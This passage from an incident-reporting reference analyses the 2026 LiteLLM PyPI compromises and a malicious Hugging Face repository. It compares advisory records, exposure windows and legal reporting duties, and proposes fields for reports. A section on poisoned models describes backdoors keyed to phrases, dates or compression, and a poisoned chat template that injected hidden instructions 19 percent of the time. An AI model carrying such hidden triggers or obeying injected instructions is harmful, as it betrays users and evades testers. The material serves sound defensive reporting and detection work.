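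More seriously, the advice covers too few people. Both the PYSEC and GitHub advisories tell anyone who has "installed and run the project" to assume their credentials may be exposed. But the payload in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, so people who had installed that version but never used it were also at risk.

The PYSEC advisory attributes the theft to code that ran when a program imported any module from the package. But 1.82.8 didn't need an import, and the payload in 1.82.7 ran only with the proxy module. NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert for the English health service, describes both versions as running whenever Python started, which is wrong for 1.82.7. This is the safer error, since it would lead people to investigate too many machines rather than too few.

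The PYSEC advisory is still the most useful of the four for someone investigating a computer. It lists the kinds of secrets the malware collected and gives the backdoor's false name, "System Telemetry Service". It was published at 16:15 UTC on 24 March, about three hours after the quarantine, and GitHub published its advisory the next day.

### One identifier for two attacks

The MAL record's publication time is 11:15 UTC on 24 March, more than 40 minutes before PyPI received its first report. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), a copy of the record in a European vulnerability database, includes raw data that explains the early time. OpenSSF's Package Analysis project, which automatically runs new packages and watches what they do, dated its finding on version 1.82.8 to 11:15. OpenSSF's collection made its first import for this record at 22:11 on 24 March, from Google's open-source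 security team, and didn't import the Package Analysis finding until 26 March.

If the automated tool finished its analysis at 11:15, it had identified the malware nearly two hours before PyPI quarantined LiteLLM. An alert sent directly to PyPI might have shortened the exposure window considerably. The raw data doesn't show whether anyone saw the result at the time.

In May the record listed only the two March versions. The current copy, OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), also covers 1.107.0, the malicious release from October. The only dated source it lists for that version arrived on 29 October, eight days after the attack. Because both attacks share one identifier, a developer who dealt with the March attack and told a scanner to ignore MAL-2026-2144 might not get a warning about October's. The record also still lists PYSEC-2026-2 as an alias, or another name for the same problem, although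 that advisory covers only the March versions.

The text about 1.107.0 contradicts itself. The main description explains how the release steals credentials and installs a backdoor. In a later passage, Amazon Inspector, Amazon's security-scanning service, reports observing no code that does either, yet the record credits it as a finder. The main description has much better support because it names the three malicious files and explains what each one does, and LiteLLM has confirmed the compromise.

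The record lists indicators of compromise, traces such as file hashes and server addresses that may reveal an infection. The list includes hashes for the October files but not the March ones. It gives the server that received the data stolen in March, but omits the server that sent instructions to the March backdoor and the one that received the October data. The October server's address appears in the main description, but a program that loaded only the list would not block it.

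The MAL record also covers only PyPI. Help Net Security reported that, in October, Docker images tagged `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` still contained the malicious build for almost an hour after PyPI removed its copy. A team that pulled `latest` may not have written down a version number to compare with the record.

Some companies have introduced further errors when copying the record. Strobes, which sells security testing, presents two hashes as indicators of compromise in *MAL-2026-2144* (2026). In the original record, those hashes identify the reports from Google and Package Analysis, not malicious files. A defender who searched for them would find nothing, even on an infected computer.

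Copying can also inflate counts. Safety, a company that sells tools for blocking dangerous packages, has two entries for the March attack. *SFTY-20260324-28516* (2026) has its own description of the malware, while *SFTY-20260324-33085* (2026) repeats text from the MAL record. Anyone who counted entries would count the attack twice.

### Forty minutes or three hours?

Published estimates of the exposure window for the March attack range from about 40 minutes to three hours. One of the short estimates comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, a follow-up published the day after the attack. The estimates that give a starting time all use 10:39 UTC, when the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7, so the disagreement is mainly about when PyPI quarantined the package.

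| Source | Quarantine time (UTC) | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 11:19, from its stated duration | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch | 11:25 | 46 minutes |
| PyPI | About 13:11, counting from 10:39 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Snyk and NHS England | 13:38 | About 3 hours |

PyPI imposed the quarantine, so its figure is the best available. It published intervals rather than clock times and didn't say which upload it was counting from. If it counted from the second upload, at 10:52, the quarantine began at about 13:24. Whichever upload it counted from, the window was much longer than 46 minutes and a little shorter than three hours.

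FutureSearch's 11:25 and LiteLLM's 40 minutes can't be right, because McMahon didn't open the public issue until 11:48. He describes himself in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) as the engineer who got PyPI to quarantine LiteLLM. Neither FutureSearch nor LiteLLM explains where its figure came from.

Snyk doesn't give a source for 13:38 either. It may be when someone noticed the quarantine rather than when PyPI imposed it. NHS England gives the same time, but that doesn't necessarily confirm it, since both times may have come from the same source.

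The short estimates had practical consequences. LiteLLM warned anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 that they might be affected. But the same page included two user-contributed scripts for searching a company's build logs, and both only checked jobs that started by 12:44. A team that changed only the date in a script would have missed any job that started in at least the last 27 minutes before the quarantine. If the team had no other affected jobs, the script would have reported "No matches found."

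The choice of window also explains why two download counts differ. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions up to 11:25, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 in total. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported "over 40 thousand downloads", which fits the shorter window. If PyPI and FutureSearch counted the same way, about 72,000 downloads happened after 11:25, when FutureSearch believed they had stopped.

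Of the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency, 2,054 (88 percent) would have accepted a malicious version. FutureSearch describes these packages as "unprotected" in its subtitle, though it acknowledges that a developer could install one safely by using an older lock file. The 88 percent figure is compatible with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of installations were taking the newest version, because PyPI was estimating installations, not packages.

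### How downloads and domains become victims

The full title of FutureSearch's article includes the question "Were You One of the 47,000?", but that number refers to downloads, not people. The article also treats the 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 as separate environments in which the malware ran, which the download log can't establish.

Hudson Rock counted 2,488 corporate domains linked to an archive of data stolen in the LiteLLM attack, while another company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organizations at close to 2,500. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) says the attack affected over 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines, but it doesn't explain how the pipelines were counted or what made an organization "impacted". Its figure for organizations may come from one of the two companies, and they may have examined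 the same archive, so the three similar numbers may not be independent measurements.

The OECD labels the summaries in both its LiteLLM entries as AI-generated and warns readers not to report the monitor's information as the OECD's official view. The entries describe the same attack, but one lists workers and businesses as affected groups, while the other lists only businesses and adds reputational harm. The August entry calls LiteLLM an AI system, although LiteLLM passes requests to models and isn't a model itself. A researcher who used the monitor to count AI incidents would have to merge the two entries and decide whether a theft of passwords from AI developers belongs in the total.

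### The short trail of Open-OSS/privacy-filter

The repository that impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter has a much shorter public record. HiddenLayer identified the malware on the afternoon of 7 May 2026, reported it to Hugging Face and published a notice with advice for Windows users the same day. Hugging Face then removed the repository.

HiddenLayer was careful with the download count. Its title doesn't mention a number, and its first paragraph refers to "over 200k (likely artificially inflated) downloads". It gave the same caution with its later figure of about 244,000. That caution is easily lost when others repeat the number. A headline that gave either figure as the malware's reach would be misleading, even if the number matched the download counter.

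HiddenLayer's notice doesn't include a MAL, GHSA or CVE identifier. Someone may have created a record elsewhere, but a company that relied on the notice would have had to enter the details into its own tools.

An OSV record could in principle describe such a repository, because the format can identify software by a Git repository's address and commits, and Hugging Face stores its models in Git repositories. But OpenSSF's definition covers packages in registries, not models on a hub. A tool would also have to use the record, and a scanner that reads package names from a lock file won't detect a model that a program requests by name when it runs.

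Most of what the public knows about malicious models that Hugging Face has removed comes from the people who reported them, including JFrog, ReversingLabs and Hala Ali. Once a repository is gone, other researchers can't easily check those reports unless someone kept a copy. For privacy-filter, the lost evidence would include the page's list of 667 likes, which HiddenLayer used to argue that the repository's popularity was fake.

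### Who writes the reports?

Many of the most detailed reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Snyk published one of the fullest timelines of the March attack, and its guide to checking for the malware ends by telling readers to scan with Snyk. Both of Safety's entries advertise the company's firewall. HiddenLayer sells security products for AI systems. Even the NHS England alert sent readers to a vendor, Endor Labs, to check for the malicious versions and remove the malware. ITPro also attributed the main technical finding to Endor Labs.

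These companies do work that perhaps nobody else does. Endor Labs saved details of the malicious uploads before PyPI deleted them, and Snyk's timeline relies on those details. But a larger or more frightening attack helps these companies sell their products, and that incentive matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, Snyk lists projects such as DSPy and MLflow, which changed their requirements to exclude the malicious versions, under "Confirmed impact". Those changes were precautions and don't show that the malware ran on anyone's computer.

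The amount of independent confirmation varies from claim to claim:

- **The malicious code.** This has strong confirmation from PyPI, LiteLLM and FutureSearch, which was a LiteLLM user rather than a security vendor. The OSV copy of the PYSEC record also links to evidence in PyPI's tool for inspecting packages, so other people could examine the release for themselves.
- **The exposure window.** PyPI's figure comes from the organization that ran the registry, but outsiders have only its intervals and not the logs behind them.
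- **The attackers' identity.** Wiz found the same encryption key in the malware from the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks and from an attack on another scanner, KICS. Anyone with the three samples can repeat the comparison. It is good evidence of a connection, though different people could have shared the malware.
- **The number of victims.** The largest estimates come from security companies. Comet confirmed its own exposure from its installation logs, but this can't confirm a total for everyone else.
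- **The privacy-filter malware.** Hugging Face's decision to remove the repository supports HiddenLayer's warning, but the published details of what the malware did come mainly from HiddenLayer.

Companies that suffer an attack have incentives too, including an incentive to play it down. A 40-minute window made LiteLLM's compromise look less serious than a window of two and a half hours would have. That doesn't show that LiteLLM chose the number for this reason, especially as FutureSearch reached a similar one without the same incentive.

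LiteLLM handled the errors in its early statements about the October attack well. It left the statements online, added dated notes that some had proved inaccurate or incomplete, and linked to a corrected account. But news articles based on those statements can stay online without the notes. The day after the attack, for example, Help Net Security accurately reported that LiteLLM suspected the attacker had got in through a recently patched vulnerability. A day later, LiteLLM traced the entry to a key it had failed to revoke.

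## Who is legally required to report them?

Most of the reports described so far were voluntary. HiddenLayer had no evident legal duty to tell Hugging Face about Open-OSS/privacy-filter, and Callum McMahon had none to tell PyPI about LiteLLM. Each of the seven sets of rules in the table requires reports only from certain organizations, and only when an event has had, or could have, certain effects. None requires people to report a malicious package or model merely because they found one.

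The table shows the legal reporting requirements as of December 2026. A CSIRT is a national computer security incident response team, ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

| Law | In force? | Who must report | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for manufacturers | Businesses that supply hardware or software in the EU | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours | A national CSIRT and ENISA | Fixed vulnerabilities, but not the reports |
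| NIS2 (EU) | Yes, through national laws | Mostly medium and large organizations in listed sectors | A significant incident affecting their services | 24 hours | A national CSIRT or authority | Only what authorities decide to disclose |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Providers of models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No publication required |
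| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not yet | Providers of those systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days | The national market surveillance authority | No publication required |
| CIRCIA (US) | No | Critical-infrastructure organizations that the final rule covers | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment | CISA | Anonymized summaries |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 |
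| RAISE Act (New York) | No, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly state report |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is the closest fit for a malicious dependency. It covers products that connect to a device or network. The manufacturer, meaning the business that supplies the product under its own name, must report a vulnerability if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it on someone's system without permission. The manufacturer must also report severe incidents. Freshfields explains that these include incidents that have led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems.

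A compromised release fits that second definition well. The Act's recitals give the similar example of an attacker putting malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses for security updates. The possibility of harm is enough, so the manufacturer doesn't need proof that the code harmed anyone.

After the 24-hour early warning, the manufacturer must send a fuller notification with an initial assessment by the 72-hour mark. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of that notification. For an exploited vulnerability, it is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

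All these periods depend on when the manufacturer became aware of the event. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission interprets awareness in line with existing guidance on data breaches, which requires a reasonable degree of certainty. A manufacturer that sees an alarming post on GitHub can therefore investigate briefly before it is considered aware.

An early warning sent within the 24-hour deadline may still arrive too late to stop downloads. In both 2026 attacks, PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM releases within hours, and the October attacker was trying stolen credentials the same day. The warning is more useful for helping other organizations find infected machines and replace their secrets.

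Manufacturers file through a single ENISA website, which opened on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that they have to enter each notification by hand because the site has no interface for automatic filing. They also have to choose the right national CSIRT, usually the one in the country where they make most of their product security decisions. If they choose the wrong one, they may have to file again. The CSIRT passes the notification to its counterparts wherever the product is available, but it can delay this if sharing would create a greater security risk.

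The notifications themselves are not public. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency adds fixed vulnerabilities to the European Vulnerability Database and prepares a trend report every two years, while CSIRTs can inform the public if necessary. The FAQ describes no equivalent public database for severe incidents, the category most compromised releases would fall into. People might therefore learn of such an incident mainly from the manufacturer. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* notes that manufacturers must inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

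The consequences for a manufacturer that does not report are less clear. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) describes the duty as enforceable since 11 September, but the Act's article on fines does not apply until 11 December 2027. That article exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still report.

### Volunteers and open-source stewards

An individual who publishes a free package as a volunteer normally has no reporting duty under the CRA, however many people use it. The Act covers software supplied as part of a commercial activity, and the Commission has tried to explain where that begins for open-source projects. In March 2026 it circulated a draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) with several examples:

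- A volunteer can accept donations, even if they exceed the project's costs, but giving security updates only to donors amounts to charging a price.
- A volunteer can sell optional training or consultancy for a free tool.
- An individual can charge for support bundled with the software if the money only covers costs, which may include reasonable living expenses.
- Someone who can add code to a project but doesn't control its releases is a contributor and isn't responsible for the software.

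According to Orrick's summary, the final guidance, adopted on 27 July, takes the same approach to donations, separate support services and contributors. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes stewards as legal persons that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. This could include a foundation but not an individual. Stewards will have to keep a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities.

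Stewards' reporting duties start on 11 December 2027. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists stewards beside manufacturers without saying that their duties start later. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page includes the qualification "once applicable".

Even then, Article 24(3) will require stewards to report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product, and severe incidents only if these affect systems the stewards provide for its development. An attack on a foundation's build server could therefore be reportable, but the theft of a password from a volunteer's own laptop might not be. The Act also exempts stewards from its fines.

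A company can be a manufacturer even if its package is free. The Commission's draft gives the example of a free VPN app that sells access to more servers. By the same reasoning, Mistral AI would probably be the manufacturer of `mistralai`, its free package for accessing its paid models. The malicious version of that package appeared in May 2026, before the reporting duty began, but Mistral AI would probably have to report a similar attack now.

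### Duties that depend on size or harm

NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services, covers sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. With some exceptions, it leaves out organizations with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organization, or considerable damage to other people. For cloud providers and some other digital services, one of the EU's thresholds is a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. After the early warning, the organization must submit a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later.

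The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower in most respects. It requires death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Stolen API keys wouldn't normally be enough. Stolen personal data is a harder case because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

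The AI Act's reporting duty for general-purpose models applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A voluntary code of practice for these providers sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

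SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most malicious dependencies would not meet its definition of a critical safety incident. Unauthorized modification of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that found a backdoor in its weights before anyone was hurt might not have to report it unless another part of the definition applied. The RAISE Act also focuses on frontier models, so it will have little relevance to maintainers of ordinary packages.

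CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, could require far more organizations to report. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites CISA's estimate that the rule it proposed in 2024 would apply to about 316,000. They would have to report unauthorized access gained through a supply-chain compromise, so an incident involving a malicious package could be reportable even if it didn't shut down the victim's services.

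Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but organizations don't have to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA sent that rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that it was still there on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date, but the requirements it describes come from the proposed rule. Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* points out that the draft final rule isn't public, so its coverage could change.

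### Three parties

Suppose a company with ten employees maintains a popular free package and sells a paid version in the EU, and an attacker publishes a compromised release. If the paid version contains the malicious code, the CRA clearly requires the company to report it, despite its size. If the attack affects only the free version, the company is probably a steward for that version, which would mean it has no duty to report until December 2027. NIS2 usually doesn't cover a company this small, and the AI laws in the table would apply only if the company also provided one of the systems or models they cover.

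LiteLLM was compromised in October, after the CRA's reporting duty began. The case shows how difficult the distinction can be, because the private registry was unaffected. If a company had a paid product in that registry, its duty to report might depend on whether the attacker, who controlled the release pipeline, could also have put malicious code into that product. Notifications are confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell from the ENISA platform whether such a company had filed one.

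The second party is a hub that hosted a malicious model. None of these laws clearly requires it to report a stranger's upload. Under the CRA's recitals, hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it on the market, and under the AI Act a hub doesn't become a model's provider just by hosting it. NIS2 might apply if the hub is large enough and counts as a cloud provider or online marketplace. But a malicious upload can harm users while the hub itself works normally, so it may not count as a significant incident affecting the hub's service. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is more likely to require a NIS2 report because the attackers entered the company's own production systems.

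This leaves a gap for cases such as Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The uploader was apparently a criminal, Hugging Face was the host, and HiddenLayer was an outsider. The CRA will eventually let anyone voluntarily report a threat to a product through ENISA's platform, but that function wasn't available when the platform opened.

The third party that may have to report is the business that loaded the package or model. Its duty to report depends on what it does and what it lost. The CRA would normally not apply to the comment-sorting service, because it runs on the developer's own server and customers don't install a product. By contrast, Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes an insurer whose customers install its mobile app. The insurer would have to report a severe incident affecting the app, but not one affecting only the general-purpose cloud service behind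 it. If the app contained a malicious package, the insurer would therefore have to report as the app's manufacturer, even though someone else wrote the package.

The comment-sorting service's most likely reporting duty comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If the malware exposed customers' personal data, the business would have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. If no customer data was exposed, as in Comet's case after the March LiteLLM attack, the business would probably have nothing to report under the GDPR. A larger business in a listed sector would also have to consider NIS2, and a US one may have to consider CIRCIA once the final rule takes effect.

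### Should more people have to report?

The best argument for a wider duty is that hubs don't have to report, though they may know which accounts or internet addresses downloaded a malicious model, which outsiders usually don't. If a hub had to report confirmed cases, a record would remain after it deleted the repository, and the authorities could help it warn the people affected. Early reports can also show that several attacks share a source. CISA's Chris Butera argued that "one organization's detection is another's protection" in November, when the agency introduced a more detailed voluntary form.

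A broad duty could also make useful reports harder to find. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes objections that CIRCIA's proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of low-impact incidents and gather sensitive information from victims. The problem would be worse if hubs had to report every scanner warning, since most warnings are false alarms and many confirmed finds appear to be researchers' demonstrations.

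Duplicate reports are another problem, because a single compromised release can affect thousands of businesses, each with its own duty to report. One business might also have to report the same theft under the GDPR, NIS2 and the CRA. *It's LIVE* counts the CRA's single filing as an advantage over the separate national filings required under the GDPR and NIS2, but the CRA filing doesn't replace those. CIRCIA's proposed rule would excuse an organization from reporting to CISA if it had already reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements. Some duplication is still useful, since a second victim may have found a server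 or stolen file that the first one missed.

Volunteers have the strongest case for an exemption. Someone who maintains a package at weekends may not see a warning for 24 hours, and is unlikely to have a lawyer who can work out which CSIRT to notify. They might stop publishing if they had a legal duty to report. The CRA is right to put the burden on businesses that sell products containing the volunteer's code, but this may leave no one required to report an attack on a package that companies use only in their own systems.

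A narrower duty on large hubs and package registries would be easier to defend. It could cover only uploads that they have confirmed as malicious and people have downloaded, with demonstrations marked as such. This might be manageable for Hugging Face, where researchers have confirmed few malicious models. It would be harder for PyPI, which is run by a non-profit foundation and receives thousands of malware reports a year. PyPI would need a way to submit cases in bulk, which ENISA's platform doesn't yet offer.

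## What should a report record?

If the developer of the comment-sorting service hears that attackers have compromised LiteLLM, they need to know whether the service ever installed a malicious version, whether the payload ran, and what it could have read. A notice that gives only a package name and a download count does little to answer these questions.

The list of fields below is this reference's own synthesis, drawn from the failures in the documented cases. No standards body has adopted it.

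| Field | What to record | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identity | Registry or hub, full name, every malicious version or commit, and a hash for each file | Whether a particular copy is the malicious one |
| How it became malicious | Whether someone made it to do harm or took over a legitimate project, and by what route | Whether other projects should look for the same break-in |
| Trigger | Installation, loading, import, a date, a phrase or an agent's decision | Whether having the file means the payload ran |
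| Observed behaviour | What it did in a test, kept apart from what its code suggests | How serious an infection would be |
| Strength of evidence | Who observed the behaviour and whether anyone else has repeated the test | Whether to act at once or investigate first |
| Exposure window | Start and end in UTC, for each place that offered it | Which build logs to search |
| Downloads | The number, who counted it, the period, and what one download means | How widely to send a warning |
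| Dependents and derivatives | Packages, applications and adapted models that use it | Whom else to contact |
| Credentials at risk | Each kind of secret the payload looked for | Which secrets to replace first |
| Indicators of compromise | Files, hashes and server addresses, with dates | How to search a machine that has no installation logs |
| Required action | Steps in order, for each group of users | What to do now |
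| How it was found | The event or tool that revealed it | What kind of monitoring to pay for |
| Scanners that passed it | Tool, version, time and result | How far to trust a clean result on a similar file |
| Removal and sample | When it was removed, and who keeps a copy and the logs | Whether others can still download it or check the report |
| Actor | Criminal, researcher, AI system or unknown, with the evidence | Whom to contact, and how to count the case |

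### Details that are easy to get wrong

A report should record a hash for every file in a malicious version, since one version can consist of several files. Help Net Security reports that the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 reached PyPI in seven builds for macOS, Linux and Windows, so a record with a single hash would leave out the other six files. After the March attack, LiteLLM published hashes for its clean releases but not for the malicious ones. Users could check that an old copy was clean, but they couldn't identify the malware in an unlabelled backup from that list.

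A report should be equally precise about how the compromise reached the project. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM's own script installed Trivy through apt, a standard Linux installer, and always fetched the newest version. A project that checked only whether it had used one of the altered `trivy-action` tags would have missed this route.

The steps a report requires of users have to account for what triggers the malicious code. In its March notice, LiteLLM told users to check their version with `pip show litellm`, a command that could launch the payload in version 1.82.8. In October the company warned users not to run pip first. According to IT-Administrator, it also warned that a machine may be infected even if a search finds none of the listed files.

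A report may also need to record more than one exposure window. In October, malicious Docker images remained available for almost an hour after the PyPI window ended, or about half an hour on GitHub's container registry. A team that used the PyPI times to search for these images would have stopped too early.

The sentiment classifier described earlier shows what a list of dependents could contain. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to it in 449 code repositories, and 82 applications on Hugging Face that used it. Five repositories shipped it inside production container images. If someone discovered a real payload in the model, Hugging Face could contact the owners of the 82 applications the same day. It would also be worth contacting the five repositories early, because people who run their images may not know the model is inside.

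The list of credentials should help people decide what to replace first. A developer with both a PyPI token and a password for a test database should replace the token first because, as PyPI warns, attackers use stolen tokens to compromise more packages.

The last two rows of the table are easy to neglect during an emergency. The October attacker used one engineer's account to delete the records of LiteLLM's release jobs, which left investigators with fewer logs. A company that copies such records to a separate system as they are made would still have them. The actor often has to be recorded as "unknown". If an AI system published the component, the record should also name the organization that was running it, since someone has to stop the system and answer questions.

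### Extra fields for a poisoned model

A poisoned model has no malicious program to identify, so the evidence consists of what the model does in tests. A useful report needs five more fields:

| Field | What to record | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The exact parent or parents, with commits | Which clean version to compare it with or return to |
| Trigger, if known | The phrase, date or other condition | Whether the user's own inputs could set it off |
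| Rate of the behaviour | Successes and attempts, with and without the trigger | How many tests a negative result requires |
| Test conditions | Template, compression, settings, system date and available tools | Whether the finding applies to the user's version |
| How to reproduce it | The prompts, and the rule for judging each answer | Whether outsiders can confirm the finding |

The success rate matters because a backdoor may not work every time. In the AgentDojo tests of a poisoned chat template, the hidden instruction succeeded 19 percent of the time with Qwen3-8B. At that rate, someone who tried it ten times would have about a one-in-eight chance of seeing it fail every time, and might wrongly report that the model was clean.

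A rate of wrong answers also needs a baseline, since 30 wrong answers in 100 tests prove little by themselves. The tester should run the same questions without the trigger, and on the base model too if it is available.

A report should record the test conditions because they can change the result. A model built to misbehave only after compression will pass a test at full precision, and one with a date trigger will pass if the test machine's date doesn't activate it. If the trigger isn't known, the report should leave the trigger field empty and describe the behaviour and when it appeared, since an invented explanation would lead other testers to try the wrong inputs.

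### Two completed records

The records below cover `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model` and the March attack on LiteLLM. "*Empty*" marks a value missing from the published accounts of the case cited in this reference. The five fields for poisoned models don't apply to either case, because the Qwen2 impostor contained no model and LiteLLM is a package.

| Field | `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model` | LiteLLM, March 2026 |
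|---|---|---|
| Exact identity | Hugging Face; `pytorch_model.bin`, 10,240 bytes. Commit hash: *Empty*. File hash: *Empty* | PyPI; versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. File hashes: *Empty* |
| How it became malicious | The uploader made it that way | Attackers used publishing credentials stolen through Trivy |
| Trigger | Loading the file in PyTorch. Effect of the newer restricted loading: *Empty* | 1.82.7: importing the proxy module. 1.82.8: the same, or any start of Python |
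| Observed behaviour | Tried to open a reverse shell | Collected secrets, sent them out and installed a backdoor |
| Strength of evidence | The finder's analysis and test. Independent repetition: *Empty* | Confirmed by PyPI, LiteLLM and FutureSearch |
| Exposure window | From 27 March 2026, 09:50. Time zone: *Empty*. End: *Empty* | 24 March 2026, 10:39 to about 13:11 UTC, or about 13:24 if PyPI counted from the second upload |
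| Downloads | 108 on the hub's counter when reported. Number that loaded it: *Empty* | More than 119,000, counted by PyPI. Number of machines: *Empty* |
| Dependents and derivatives | *Empty* | 2,054 PyPI packages would have accepted a malicious version. Number that received one: *Empty* |
| Credentials at risk | Anything the user's account could read | SSH keys, cloud, Kubernetes and database credentials, API keys, cryptocurrency wallets |
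| Indicators of compromise | Connection to 18.138.220.214, port 11014 | `litellm_init.pth`, 34,628 bytes (1.82.8 only); a false "System Telemetry Service"; two server addresses in LiteLLM's notice |
| Required action | If the file was loaded, treat the machine as compromised and replace its credentials | Replace every secret on the machine and look for the backdoor |
| How it was found | A research scan that ran models | A bug in the malware crashed a user's computer |
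| Scanners that passed it | Some of the hub's scanners returned "No issue"; others were still queued. Which ones: *Empty* | *Empty*. OpenSSF's Package Analysis has a finding on 1.82.8 dated 11:15 UTC |
| Removal and sample | Removed within two days of the report. Exact time: *Empty*. Public sample: *Empty* | Deleted by 16:00 UTC. Endor Labs saved details. Complete public sample: *Empty* |
| Actor | *Empty*. The account was `NoSpaceAvailable` | Criminals, whom researchers identify as TeamPCP. Names: *Empty* |

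The missing commit hash is the most serious gap in the first record. Ali believes the uploader was refining the payload from one commit to the next. If so, someone who downloaded the model on the first day may have received a different file from the one she analysed, possibly with a different server address. That person could search for the published address, find nothing and wrongly conclude that the machine was clean. A hash for each version of the file would have shown whether the payload changed.

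The server address also becomes less useful over time. Amazon rents its addresses to one customer after another, so a connection to this one a year later may be unrelated to the attack. A record should list each address with the dates when the attacker was known to control it.

Most of what is missing from the LiteLLM record is information about victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) quotes Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, as expecting more breach disclosures and extortion attempts in the following weeks. Nobody could have recorded the number of affected machines on the day of the attack, and perhaps nobody can now, but leaving that field blank is less misleading than entering 119,000.

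### Comparison with OSV and the OECD's framework

The OSV format identifies a component better than it describes what happened. *Open Source Vulnerability format* sets out fields for the component's registry, name and affected versions or commits. Other fields list the record's aliases, credit the finder and note any withdrawal of the record.

The format has no separate field for the exposure window, the trigger, the download count or the actor. Its `published` field gives the time the advisory was published, which could be weeks after the malicious upload. A database's maintainers can put the missing information in the free-text description or in `database_specific`, a field whose contents they define. People can read either, but a tool built for only the standard fields would probably ignore both.

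The format also notes when a record last changed but not what changed. Openwall's (2026) copy of the first LiteLLM advisory shows a change more than six hours after the advisory first appeared. A security team that had acted on the earlier version would have to compare the two texts to see whether it needed to do more.

OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* lists the sources from which OSV gathers vulnerability records, including PyPI, npm and GitHub Actions, but it lists no model hub. Adding Hugging Face would be a small technical change, although someone would also have to write and check the records.

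The OECD designed its framework for a purpose other than reporting malicious dependencies. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) reduced 88 possible criteria to 29, seven of them mandatory. They kept criteria that appeared in at least three of four existing systems or supplied something essential. The four systems were the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its product-recall portal, its AI incident monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. None is a database for security teams, so this method was unlikely to produce a field for file hashes.

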